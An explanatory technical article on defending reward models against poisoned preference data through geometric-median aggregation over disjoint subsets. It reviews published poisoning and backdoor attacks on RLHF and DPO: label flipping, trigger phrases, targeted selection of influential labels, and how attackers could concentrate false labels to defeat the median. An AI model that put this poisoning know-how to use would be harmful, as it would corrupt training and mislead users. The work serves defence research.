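# Geometric-median aggregation of reward models trained on disjoint feedback subsets as a defence against poisoned preference data

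## Reward models, poisoned labels and the geometric median

Geometric-median aggregation is a proposed defence against tampering with the human judgements used to train a reward model. A reward model, usually a neural network, gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it on records of which of two responses people preferred, then train a language model to write responses that score well. Anyone who can insert false records into that data therefore gains some influence over the language model's behaviour. The defence splits the records into disjoint subsets, trains a separate reward model on each, and combines those models by their geometric median, a kind of average that a minority of bad inputs cannot shift far.

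### How comparisons become a score

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually collect these labels, fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*).

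The link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. During training, the developer already knows the choices and wants scores that make them likely, so gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to reduce the sum of −log P over all n labels. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, describe this maximum-likelihood fit as the typical approach in RLHF.

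Two consequences of the formula matter for poisoning. First, it uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same number to every score for a prompt changes nothing, and two reward models can agree on every comparison while giving quite different numbers. Second, a label's pull on the score difference is one minus the probability that the model gave to that label. If the model already puts A ahead of B by 2, a label that confirms the order has a pull of 0.12, and a label that contradicts it has a pull of 0.88 in the opposite direction. A false label therefore has the most effect where it contradicts what the model has learned from honest labels.

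Reinforcement learning then raises the language model's average score from the reward model, usually minus a penalty for drifting from the language model's starting behaviour. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model itself. It replaces the score with a constant times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model. False labels also enter DPO training, but not training that scores responses by a fixed rule, such as checking a mathematical answer. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that such training uses no outside preference labels.

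Companies do train on such feedback from the public. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training against three reward models at once: one learned from the "Love" reactions of people using the Meta AI chatbot, one from expert annotators' pairwise preferences, and one for safety. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes another production system, which also uses a preference reward model but keeps thumbs-up signals out of direct optimisation because users tend to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The system uses those signals only to help rank candidate responses.

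### Who could poison the labels

Preference poisoning means adding or altering preference labels to change what the trained model rewards or does. An attacker may flip existing labels or inject new comparisons, including their prompts and responses. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) stresses that flipping is more limited because the attacker cannot control the texts. Yang and colleagues consider it more plausible than injection because it does not require a large batch of new records.

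Poisoning differs from ordinary noise because it is deliberate. Reward models tolerate a good deal of random error and disagreement among annotators. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be swapped at random before the models' reward margin fell by half. But Wu and colleagues came close to 100% success in one setting by choosing which 0.3% of the labels to flip. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that poisoned reward models stay accurate on clean comparisons, so measuring that accuracy is a poor way to detect poisoning. Reviewers cannot simply read the labels and remove the false ones either, because a preference has no correct answer to check it against, and a strange choice may be sincere.

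Crowdworkers are the most obvious source of poisoned labels. Wu and colleagues consider attackers who sign up as annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, get hired through an outsourcing firm, or pay existing annotators to answer as instructed. An attacker could also use fake accounts or malware that submits comparisons on a user's behalf. All of these methods take effort or money, so Wu and colleagues let the attacker flip at most a fixed number of labels.

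Ordinary users are the second group. According to *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025), feedback datasets for both open and closed models typically come from people using the model "in the wild". In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a user who can only write prompts and vote responses up or down can plant false facts or insecure coding patterns in a model later trained on those votes.

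Publishers of open datasets are in a stronger position than either, since they control every prompt, response and label in the comparisons they release. Tampered training software could also alter labels before training. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers hostile third-party tools, and reports over 8 million downloads for TRL, a legitimate open-source library.

It is hard to know how often anyone attempts this. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which attacks image generators through crowdsourced preference data, acknowledges that its threat model assumes the attacker has access to the workforce and that this assumption can't be verified.

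### The geometric median

The geometric median of m points is the point with the smallest sum of distances to them:

med(x₁, …, xₘ) = the z that minimises ‖z − x₁‖ + … + ‖z − xₘ‖

The geometric median minimises the sum of distances to the points, whereas the mean minimises the sum of squared distances. On a line, the geometric median is the ordinary median. The MIT course notes *The spatial median* (2005) prove that in higher dimensions it always exists and is unique unless all the points lie on one line. The coordinate-wise median, a different generalisation, takes the ordinary median of each coordinate separately.

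Suppose five reward models, each trained on its own subset of the labels, have just two parameters. The four honest models are at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), the corners of a square centred at (1, 1), and an attacker has moved the fifth to (100, 100). The table gives the three kinds of average for this case and three variations on it. In the last two columns, the fifth model is back at (100, 100) and the averages are in the original coordinates.

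| | Attacker at (100, 100) | Attacker at (1000, 1000) | Axes turned by 45° | Second coordinate multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (20.8, 20.8) | (200.8, 200.8) | (20.8, 20.8) | (20.8, 20.8) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Geometric median | (1.58, 1.58) | (1.58, 1.58) | (1.58, 1.58) | (1.19, 1.94) |

The mean is 28 units from the honest centre, the coordinate-wise median 1.41 and the geometric median 0.82. Moving the attacker's point ten times further out moves the mean further away but leaves both medians where they were. The geometric median minimises the sum of distances to the inputs, and each distance has a slope of exactly 1, however far away the input is. Each input therefore pulls the estimate towards itself with the same force, and the geometric median is the point where these pulls cancel. The attacker can choose the direction of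 one pull but not its strength, whereas under the mean the pull grows with distance.

No general formula gives the geometric median, so one computes it by iteration. The standard method dates from 1937 and bears the name of Endre Weiszfeld:

1. Start from some point z, for example the mean.
2. Measure the distance from z to each input.
3. Give each input a weight of one divided by its distance.
4. Replace z by the weighted average of the inputs.
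5. Repeat from the second step until z hardly moves.

The first three rounds move the estimate from the example's mean, (20.8, 20.8), to (6.84, 6.84), (2.60, 2.60) and then (1.74, 1.74). Later rounds converge more slowly to (1.58, 1.58). The attacker's share of the total weight drops from 6% in the first round to 0.2% at the end, but never reaches zero. Fritz, Filzmoser and Croux (2010), in *A comparison of algorithms for the multivariate L1-median*, note that the geometric median may downweight an observation but never removes it, so outliers always have a slight influence.

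Weiszfeld's original rule gets stuck if z lands on an input, because the distance is then zero and the weight infinite. This would happen immediately in the example if the search started from the coordinate-wise median, (2, 2), which is one of the five inputs. Vardi and Zhang fixed the rule in 2000 by checking the combined pull of the other inputs. If it is at most 1, the current input is the median and the search stops. At (2, 2) it is 1.41, so the search continues. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) uses a simpler fix, which sets a small minimum for every distance. According to *RoPoLL* (2026), the Vardi–Zhang version reduces the error by at least a constant factor per round whenever the inputs are not all on one line. Each round computes only m distances and one weighted average, which is negligible compared with training m reward models.

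### Breakdown, shifts and scales

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of inputs that an attacker must control to move it arbitrarily far. It is 1/m for the mean, because one input is enough, and 1/2 for the geometric median, a figure that Fritz and colleagues take from Lopuhaa and Rousseeuw (1991), in *Breakdown Points of Affine Equivariant Estimators of Multivariate Location and Covariance Matrices*. If the estimate is very far from the honest inputs, they all pull it back in nearly the same direction, with a combined force equal to their number, so a minority of poisoned inputs cannot hold it there. The attacker needs exactly (m + 1)/2 inputs, rounded down, which is three out of five or ten out of twenty. No estimate that moves along with its data can have a higher breakdown point. Rousseeuw (2005) reviews this limit and related ones in *Discussion of "Breakdown and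 Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*.

Breakdown refers only to unlimited error, so a minority of corrupted inputs can still shift the geometric median by a limited amount. In the example, one corrupted input in five shifted it by 0.82. How far a larger minority could shift it depends on how widely the honest inputs are scattered, and an error bound quantifies this dependence for the median posterior.

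The coordinate-wise median has the same breakdown point as the geometric median and is easier to compute, but it depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the axes by 45° moves it from (2, 2) to (1, 1), although the five models are unchanged. Minsker (2013), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, compared guarantees for the two medians when each input is the mean of one block of data. The coordinate-wise guarantee worsens as the number of coordinates grows and the geometric one does not, but the geometric one is better only from 165 coordinates upwards at 90% confidence, and from 15,806 at 99%. At both confidence levels, the geometric median therefore has the better guarantee for a neural reward model, which has far more parameters than either threshold, but not for a model with a few dozen parameters.

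Shifting or rotating all the inputs together shifts or rotates the geometric median in the same way, so an error that every input shares passes through unchanged. If annotators everywhere favour long answers, all the subset reward models will overrate length, and so will their median. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for ensembles of reward models with a common bias. As the ensemble grows, the language model trained on it converges to the one that suits the biased average reward.

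Poisoned labels can also produce an error that all the models share. If 100 false labels are scattered at random over twenty subsets, each subset receives about five. If five are enough to bias a model, all twenty models are biased in the same direction, and there is no uncorrupted majority to keep the geometric median near the correct value. The breakdown point of 1/2 refers to the share of corrupted models and does not directly give the share of corrupted labels that the method can tolerate.

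Rescaling a single coordinate can change the geometric median. Multiplying the second parameter by 10 in all five models, taking the geometric median and converting back gives (1.19, 1.94) instead of (1.58, 1.58), because differences in the second parameter now dominate the sum of distances. The coordinate-wise median is unaffected by such a change of units, which is the only respect in which it is more stable than the geometric median. Anyone combining reward models with a geometric median therefore has to choose the units first, and that choice affects the result.

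### The defence in four steps

Applied to preference labels, the defence runs as follows.

1. Split the n labels into m disjoint subsets.
2. Train one reward model on each subset.
3. Put the m subset reward models on a common scale.
4. Take their geometric median, and train the language model against the result.

How the labels are split determines how many models an attacker can corrupt. If all the labels from one annotator or account go into the same subset, 100 false labels from a single source corrupt only one of twenty models, whereas a random split would spread them across all twenty. This advantage disappears if the attacker has many accounts. The models' scores need a common scale because the Bradley–Terry formula leaves an arbitrary constant in each model's scores. Subtracting each model's score for a reference response removes the constant, but neural models can also differ in how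 widely their scores spread.

Without the third step, this is Minsker's general method for robust estimation, and his simulations indicate how well it can work under favourable conditions. He generated 300 observations from a linear model with 1,000 coefficients, only ten of them non-zero, and added an enormous error to one observation in 500 on average. He then compared the Lasso, a standard method for such sparse problems, fitted to all the data with the geometric median of four Lasso fits on 75 observations each. Over 50 runs, the median's relative error never exceeded 0.055, while the ordinary fit's exceeded 0.15 in 18 runs. A typical run contained at most one enormous error, so at most one of the four fits was bad. The errors were also random, whereas an attacker would choose them to do damage.

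Splitting the labels makes each reward model less accurate. For simple estimators, the error falls with the square root of the number of observations, so a model trained on a twentieth of the labels has about 4.5 times the error of the pooled reward model, the single model trained on all n. Combining the twenty models recovers part of the lost accuracy. The value of the defence depends on how much it recovers for neural networks and on whether the guarantees, which come from statistics with well-behaved estimators, still mean anything for such networks.

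Both depend on what the geometric median is taken over. The first option is the parameters, with each model treated as one long vector of weights. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* combines models this way when many devices train a shared model and some may send corrupted updates. The second option is the outputs. Each model scores the same list of responses, and those scores form its vector. If the list has only one response, the geometric median is the ordinary median of m numbers. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tried the ordinary median as a remedy for reward hacking, where a language model finds responses that score well without being good, but the paper was not concerned with poisoning. The third option is a probability distribution over parameters for each subset, so that the median expresses uncertainty as well as a best guess. Minsker named medians of probability measures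 as a promising direction for later work.

A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no published test of the four steps together on preference labels. The available evidence consists of theorems about subset medians, attacks on undefended reward models, and experiments that keep some of the steps and replace others. COBRA, a related method from 2025, sorts feedback into trusted and suspicious groups before combining it. *SAFER* (2025) lists COBRA with heuristic and ensemble-based filters for preference data. The closest experiment is in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026). It splits HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, into twenty parts and uses DPO to train a language model, rather than a reward model, on each. The twenty models then vote on each successive token, whereas the defence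 would take a geometric median.

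## Experiments on poisoned preference data

The geometric median tolerates a minority of corrupted reward models, so its protection against attackers who corrupt labels depends on how many false labels make one model unreliable and how many subsets those labels reach. The number of subsets reached can mostly be calculated. Published attacks give evidence on how many false labels make a model unreliable, though almost all of them target a single model trained on the whole dataset.

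### Early attacks

The experiments of 2023 and 2024 used models of roughly 3 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B write longer answers, which cost more wherever providers charge by length. They flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one on 73% of test prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86. When they instead picked the 5% at random from comparisons in which people had favoured the shorter answer, the poisoned model gave the longer answer on 57% of prompts.

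This change came from a small shift in the reward model. Before the attack, the reward model scored the longer of two responses higher in 42% of test pairs, and afterwards in 50%. Its accuracy on safety comparisons fell by one percentage point. Reinforcement learning amplified the slight bias, so a defence that prevents only large errors in the reward model could miss such an attack. Wang and colleagues also tried a simple filter that discards the 5% of examples with the highest training loss. It reduced the share of longer answers from 73% to 65%, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12%.

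*Best-of-Venom* injected new comparisons instead of flipping existing ones. In most of them, the preferred reply praised or disparaged a target such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees. The attackers added 2,000 such pairs to 44,000 from HH-RLHF, and 3,500 to the 349,000 pairs of Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit votes. Before the attack, the reward model for HH-RLHF ranked the poisoned reply above the reply people really preferred in 22% of cases. After the attack, it did so in 88%. On the Reddit data, the figure rose from 65% to 90%.

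A language model then trained for three rounds on the replies that the reward model ranked highest. In 18 of 24 attacks, the target opinion appeared more and more often and ended up in at least 10% of the top-ranked replies. With one exception, the attacks succeeded only if the reward model preferred the poisoned reply at least 83% of the time. A defence could therefore work without completely removing the poison's influence, if it kept the reward model below some such threshold. The threshold probably depends on the set-up, in which the attackers had also poisoned the examples that taught the language model to write replies.

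Of the attacks from this period, the one by Wu and colleagues needed the smallest share of the labels, 0.3%, also on LLaMA-7B. Its success rate stayed close to 100% after they applied defences designed for other kinds of poisoning. In simulated control tasks and product recommendation, their successful attacks often needed between 1% and 10% of the labels. One family of these attacks flips the comparisons that most resemble the outcome the attacker wants to promote. A very small share of the dataset can be a large share of the labels that matter for one outcome, and the calculations below show that splitting the dataset does not change this.

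According to a widely quoted comparison, an attack on DPO needs to poison only about 0.5% of the data, while an attack on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, needs 4%. The 0.5% figure comes from *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* by Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025, first released in 2024), and the 4% figure comes from earlier experiments by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr. Both figures are for backdoor attacks, after which the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

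The 0.5% figure holds only if the attacker chooses which labels to poison carefully. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 42,537 harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of its answers from 1 to 5. With 0.5% of the labels poisoned (about 212), the rating after five passes through the data was 3.42 if the attacker had selected the most influential examples and 2.26 if it had picked them at random. Random selection needed 4% poisoning to reach 3.43, and 4% is also the figure for PPO. Much of the gap between the two algorithms therefore comes from how the attacker selects examples, although Rando and Tramèr had found that selecting them by their reward difference did not help against PPO.

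Careful selection is also harder in practice than in the experiment, because the attacker needs a similar model trained on clean data. The influential examples for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B. Without a trigger, the attack on Mistral needed far more poisoned labels. Poisoning a carefully chosen 25% of the labels had the same effect as poisoning 50% at random.

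### Benchmarks and theory

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark, compared 22 language models under the same attack by poisoning their DPO training. One test poisoned 3% of the HH-RLHF comparisons to make models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever the prompt contained a trigger. Mentions rose by less than 1 percentage point on average for Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Within the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model, while in the Yi family the larger model resisted better.

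A second test poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The trigger lowered the models' helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points, but their honesty scores by at most 12. In both tests, most models behaved almost exactly like clean ones when the trigger was absent.

No single percentage of poisoned data marks the point at which a model becomes corrupted, because the results vary so much. Changing only the trigger phrase raised the Tesla attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 6% to 97%. The training method mattered less. In an experiment on Llama-2-7B, the average loss of helpfulness and harmlessness was 30 points under DPO, 29 under rDPO (one of several methods designed to tolerate wrong labels) and 23 under IPO (a variant that overfits less).

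Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share between 0.01% and 5%. The logarithm of the number of mentions rose roughly linearly with the share, and for Tesla on Llama-3-8B each additional percentage point multiplied the mentions by about four. Because the dataset stayed the same size, a higher share always meant more poisoned examples, so the experiment cannot show whether the attack depends on the share or the number.

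*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the HH-RLHF pairs in DPO training to make models speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up. The poisoning made them do so more often on new prompts, but less often than their rankings of the training pairs would suggest, so learning to rank the attacker's response higher does not guarantee that a model will write it.

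Theory gives some idea of how the attacker's effort should grow with the dataset. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, considered an attacker who can write any comparisons it likes and wants the trained model to adopt a particular policy, meaning a complete rule for how to respond. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. For single-turn responses and n honest comparisons, some attack then succeeds with at most about

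(λ‖ω‖² + 2n‖ω‖) / 0.28

added comparisons, where ω is the vector of weights that produces the target policy and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. If ω has length 1, this allows more than seven poisoned comparisons for every honest one, hundreds of times the shares in the experiments. The formula gives a number that is certainly enough, and the true requirement may be far lower. Their lower bound for DPO subtracts n, so on a large dataset it falls below zero and rules nothing out. They also concluded that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target moves away from the starting model, which sits awkwardly with the 0.5% and 4% figures.

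Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derive a more useful lower bound for an attacker who can only flip existing labels. It follows from the Bradley–Terry formula, under which flipping a label changes the derivative of the loss with respect to the score difference by exactly 1, whatever probability the model gave that label. If the model is again a weighted sum of fixed features, each flip shifts the gradient of the training loss by a fixed vector, regardless of what the model has learned. The attacker then has to find flips whose vectors add up to the required total.

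Let g be the length of the honest data's gradient at the attacker's target policy, which measures how strongly the honest labels pull training away from that policy. In DPO, each flipped label contributes at most 2β to the gradient, where β is the constant that multiplies the log ratio, so the attacker needs at least g/(2β) flips. Because the gradient is a sum over labels, doubling the dataset roughly doubles both g and the minimum number of flips if honest labels contradict the target policy. For attacks of this kind, the minimum share of labels the attacker must flip therefore stays about the same as the dataset grows.

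Yang and colleagues also derived conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. These are easier to meet when the flips' vectors are short and point in many different directions, because a few flips then have little combined effect. This result does not apply as stated to neural networks, where the effect of a flip depends on the current weights. In one of their very small experiments, they flipped seven of fifty Reddit comparisons, and two search algorithms identified exactly those seven. They had built the target from these flips, so they knew in advance that the attack could work.

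### How false labels fall across twenty subsets

Suppose a developer has n = 100,000 preference labels and splits them into m = 20 subsets of 5,000. An attacker must corrupt ten of the twenty subset reward models to break the geometric median.

Nine false labels cannot corrupt half of the twenty reward models, because they reach at most nine subsets. At least eleven models are still trained on entirely honest data, however clever the attack. This guarantee holds regardless of how much damage each label can do, and the theorem behind the median posterior likewise depends on the number of corrupted subsets. But nine labels are only 0.009% of the data, and if false labels are assigned to subsets at random, an average of 13 are enough to reach ten subsets.

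If 1% of the labels are poisoned at random, every subset will almost certainly contain some of them. A typical subset of 5,000 labels contains about 50 poisoned ones, and the probability that it contains none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²². This calculation doesn't show whether 50 poisoned labels are enough to corrupt a reward model, but they make up the same 1% of the subset as they would of the pooled data.

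Random flips show what happens when every subset receives the same share of errors. Suppose that people prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, and that someone flips 10% of all labels at random. A now wins with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

in every subset. The Bradley–Terry score gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it shrinks from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.52. Apart from sampling error, all twenty models learn a gap of 1.52, and their median is 1.52. The pooled model would have learned the same number from the same data. The damage is fairly mild, since A stays ahead of B until half the labels are wrong. Halving the gap would take flips on 19% of the labels, which fits the range of a sixth to a third that *Aligning to Illusions* found for random swaps.

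An attacker who concentrates on one topic does much more harm with far fewer labels. Suppose that 1.5% of the data concerns a particular medicine, and that the attacker controls 1% of all labels, all on this topic. The attacker then holds 1,000 of the 1,500 labels on the medicine. After a random split, each subset has about 75 labels on the topic, of which about 50 are false. If honest people choose A 90% of the time and the attacker always chooses B, A wins only 30% of the comparisons, and the score gap becomes −0.85. Nearly all the subset models learn the wrong order, and so does their median, so the corrupted subset share α is close to 100% on this topic even though the corrupted label share ε is only 1%.

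Splitting the labels by annotator instead of at random confines the false labels to the malicious annotators' models. Suppose fifty annotators supply 2,000 labels each and ten of them are malicious. A random split would make about 20% of the labels in every subset false. If each annotator's labels form a separate subset, the attackers corrupt only ten of the fifty models. The other forty keep the median near the honest values, even on a topic where the attackers coordinate their answers.

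The defence works best with one annotator per subset. If the developer keeps to twenty subsets and randomly assigns two or three annotators to each, the ten malicious annotators end up in 8.6 subsets on average and in ten in the worst case. Ten poisoned subsets are enough to break the median. The drawback of using one annotator per subset is that each model learns from only 2,000 labels and from one person's taste.

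### If a backdoor needs a fixed number of examples

A backdoor is the extreme case of a concentrated attack. If no honest prompt contains the trigger, the attacker supplies all the labels that involve it, and honest labels do little to counteract them directly. The attack then depends on whether there are enough poisoned examples for the model to learn the association, and adding honest data does not necessarily make this harder.

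*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports this pattern outside preference learning. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and included documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred of these documents were too few, but 250 were enough in every model, even though the largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

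Souly and colleagues also found that dataset size has little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers. After seeing between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5-turbo switched to German in response to a trigger in more than 80% of cases, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. They fitted a curve in which the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. According to that curve, a model trained on 5,000 examples needs only 8% fewer poisoned ones than a model trained on 100,000.

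If preference labels behave in the same way, splitting the data forces the attacker to supply more false labels. Let k be the number of false labels needed to implant a backdoor in one reward model, however much clean data there is. A reward model trained on the pooled data can then be backdoored with k false labels. With twenty subset models, the attacker must get k false labels into each of ten subsets, which takes 10 × k labels if it can choose where they go. Under a random split it takes about 20 × k, because around half the subsets receive fewer than the average. If instead the attack needs a fixed share of each model's labels, corrupting a subset of 5,000 takes one-twentieth as many false labels as corrupting the full dataset, and the advantage of splitting disappears. The table shows these calculations for 100,000 labels.

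| One model falls to | Pooled reward model | Ten subsets of the attacker's choice | Twenty subsets, random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 false labels | 90 | 900 | about 1,800 |
| 0.5% false labels | 500 | 250 | about 500 |

In the second row, splitting actually helps an attacker who can choose the subsets, since it has to poison only half the data.

None of these experiments shows which row applies to reward models, because none held the number of false preference labels fixed while varying the number of honest ones. If the 212 false labels in the DPO attack were spread over twenty subsets, each model would train on about 11 false labels among 2,127. The share would still be 0.5%, but 11 examples might be too few to teach a model anything.

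k could also be quite different for preference labels. It may be higher, because a preference label only ranks one response above another, whereas a fine-tuning example contains the exact answer the attacker wants. Training choices matter too. In the German experiment, the number of examples needed fell from 90 to 20 as the learning rate rose, and Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoning generally became more effective with more passes through the data. A developer who raises the learning rate or the number of passes to make up for the subset models' smaller datasets could therefore lose part of the protection.

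Even a twentyfold increase may not make an attack infeasible. If fifty annotators supply 2,000 labels each, one dishonest annotator could provide the 1,800 labels in the table. Those labels could corrupt about half of the twenty models if the data is split at random, but only one model in fifty if each annotator's labels form a separate subset.

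## The median posterior: a guarantee that counts subsets

When false labels corrupt the models trained on some subsets, a theorem can limit how far those models move the geometric median. Minsker, Srivastava and colleagues (2014) proved such a limit in *Robust and scalable Bayes via a median of subset posterior measures* for Bayesian models, which produce a probability distribution over parameters instead of a single best guess. They were concerned with outliers in large datasets, but they assumed nothing about what the outliers look like, so the limit also holds when an attacker chooses them to do damage.

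### Building the median posterior

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what one believes about the parameters before seeing data. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each parameter value, and the result is the posterior. For preference labels, the likelihood would be the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the recorded choices. Minsker and colleagues split the n observations into m disjoint subsets and compute a subset posterior from each:

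subset posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × (likelihood of the subset's data under θ)ᵐ

The power m corrects the width of the subset posteriors. A subset holds only n/m observations, so its ordinary posterior is about √m times as wide as the posterior from all the data, and a median of such posteriors would overstate the uncertainty. Raising the likelihood to the power m has the same effect as counting every observation m times, which narrows each subset posterior to roughly the width of the full one. Each subset posterior is then overconfident, because its centre still comes from only n/m observations. Minsker and colleagues accept this because they report only the median, whose intervals are better calibrated.

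A geometric median of distributions requires a distance between distributions. Minsker and colleagues use a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures the similarity of two parameter values, such as exp(−‖x − y‖²). The squared distance between posteriors P and Q is the average similarity of two draws from P, plus the average similarity of two draws from Q, minus twice the average similarity of a draw from P and a draw from Q. The kernel maps each posterior to a point in a Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles like ordinary space but may have infinitely many dimensions.

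The choice of kernel affects robustness. Under exp(−‖x − y‖²), two narrow posteriors 100 units apart are practically as distant as two that are 1,000 units apart, because their similarity is practically zero in both cases. An attacker's posterior could then keep some weight however far away it was, and so pull the mean of the combined distribution arbitrarily far. Minsker and colleagues show that adding the dot product of x and y to the kernel prevents this, because the distance between two posteriors is then at least the distance between their means.

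Weiszfeld's iteration then runs as it does for points, and the result, the median posterior, is a weighted mixture of the subset posteriors. Minsker and colleagues add a final step that drops every subset posterior with a weight below 1/(2m), half the average, and rescales the rest. In the earlier example of five models with two parameters, the attacker's model had 0.2% of the weight and the cut-off would be 10%. Dropping it moves the estimate from (1.58, 1.58) to (1.37, 1.37), closer to the honest centre at (1, 1). But a corrupted model that stays near the honest ones would keep its weight. The evidence for this step comes from simulations, not a proof.

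The method only works if it minimises the sum of distances, not of squared distances. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression Via Median Posterior Inference* (Sonabend, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to air pollution and 650,000 birthweights in Massachusetts, and described the combined posterior as a geometric median. But its algorithm minimises the sum of squared distances, which gives a kind of mean, so a single bad subset could move the combined posterior without limit.

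### The geometric lemma

The robustness comes from a lemma that Minsker had proved a year earlier. Let z be any point, and suppose that a share 1 − α of the inputs lies within distance r of z, with α below one half. The geometric median then lies within

r × (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

of z. If z is the true parameter value and only the corrupted models lie further than r from it, then α is the corrupted subset share and r is the honest spread.

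The proof uses the balance of pulls. Suppose the median is at a distance D from z, with D greater than r. Seen from the median, all the inputs near z lie inside a cone around the direction of z, and the sine of the cone's half-angle is r/D. Each of them pulls with force 1, of which at least √(1 − r²/D²) points towards z. The other inputs can at most pull with their full force in the opposite direction. Since the pulls cancel at the median,

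(1 − α) × √(1 − r²/D²) ≤ α

and solving for D gives the bound.

| Share of inputs further than r from z | Greatest distance of the median from z |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.03 r |
| 0.4 | 1.34 r |
| 3/7 | 1.51 r |
| 0.49 | 3.61 r |

In the five-model example, the honest models are 1.41 from the centre and one model in five is corrupted, so the lemma allows an error of up to 1.46. The actual error was 0.82. The bound can't be improved in general, but the error reaches it only if the honest models' average also happens to be off in the attacker's direction, by about 0.75r at α = 0.4.

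The bound stays close to r until the attacker nears a majority, and then rises steeply. If the attacker corrupts as many models as possible without reaching half (ten out of 21, for example), the constant is (m + 1)/(2√m), which is 2.4 for 21 models and 5.1 for 101. Adding subsets therefore makes the worst case worse if the attacker can always corrupt just under half of them.

With a single number per model, the constant is 1 for any corrupted minority, because the ordinary median stays within the range of the honest values. In the earlier example, each of the twenty subsets has 75 labels on one topic. If honest people choose response A 90% of the time, chance scatters the honest models' score gaps around 2.20 with a standard deviation of about 0.38. If nine corrupted models favour B by any margin, however large, the median falls between the two lowest of the eleven honest gaps, at about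 1.7 on average, so A still leads comfortably. This assumes that the false labels are confined to nine subsets, which a random split would not achieve.

The lemma holds for any list of vectors, including the scores that twenty neural networks give to a fixed set of responses, and it involves no Bayesian assumptions or randomness. Since z does not have to be the truth, a researcher could take it to be the scores of a pooled reward model trained on clean data and measure r directly.

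### From the lemma to a probability

Models trained on clean subsets can also be wrong by chance, and the main theorem of Minsker and colleagues allows for this. Suppose that a share κ of the subsets contains corrupted data, with κ below 1/3, and that the estimates from the other subsets are independent, each with a probability of at most 1/7 of being more than ε₀ from the truth. The probability that the geometric median is more than 1.52ε₀ from the truth then falls exponentially as m grows.

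The proof sets α to 3/7, where the lemma's constant is 1.51. For the median to be off by more than 1.52ε₀, more than 3/7 of the models must be off by more than ε₀. At most a fraction κ of the models are corrupted, so honest models must make up the rest, and a standard bound on the binomial distribution limits the probability that enough of them fail together. Without corruption, this probability is below 1.27⁻ᵐ. The guarantee no longer holds at κ = 1/3, where the corrupted models and the expected honest failures together make up exactly 3/7 of the models.

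With only twenty subsets, the guarantee weakens well before that point. The table compares the theorem's bound with the exact binomial probability that at least nine of the twenty models fail, if each honest model fails with probability 1/7.

| Corrupted models out of twenty | Bound from the theorem | Exact binomial probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 34% | 7% |
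| 6 | 92% | 32% |

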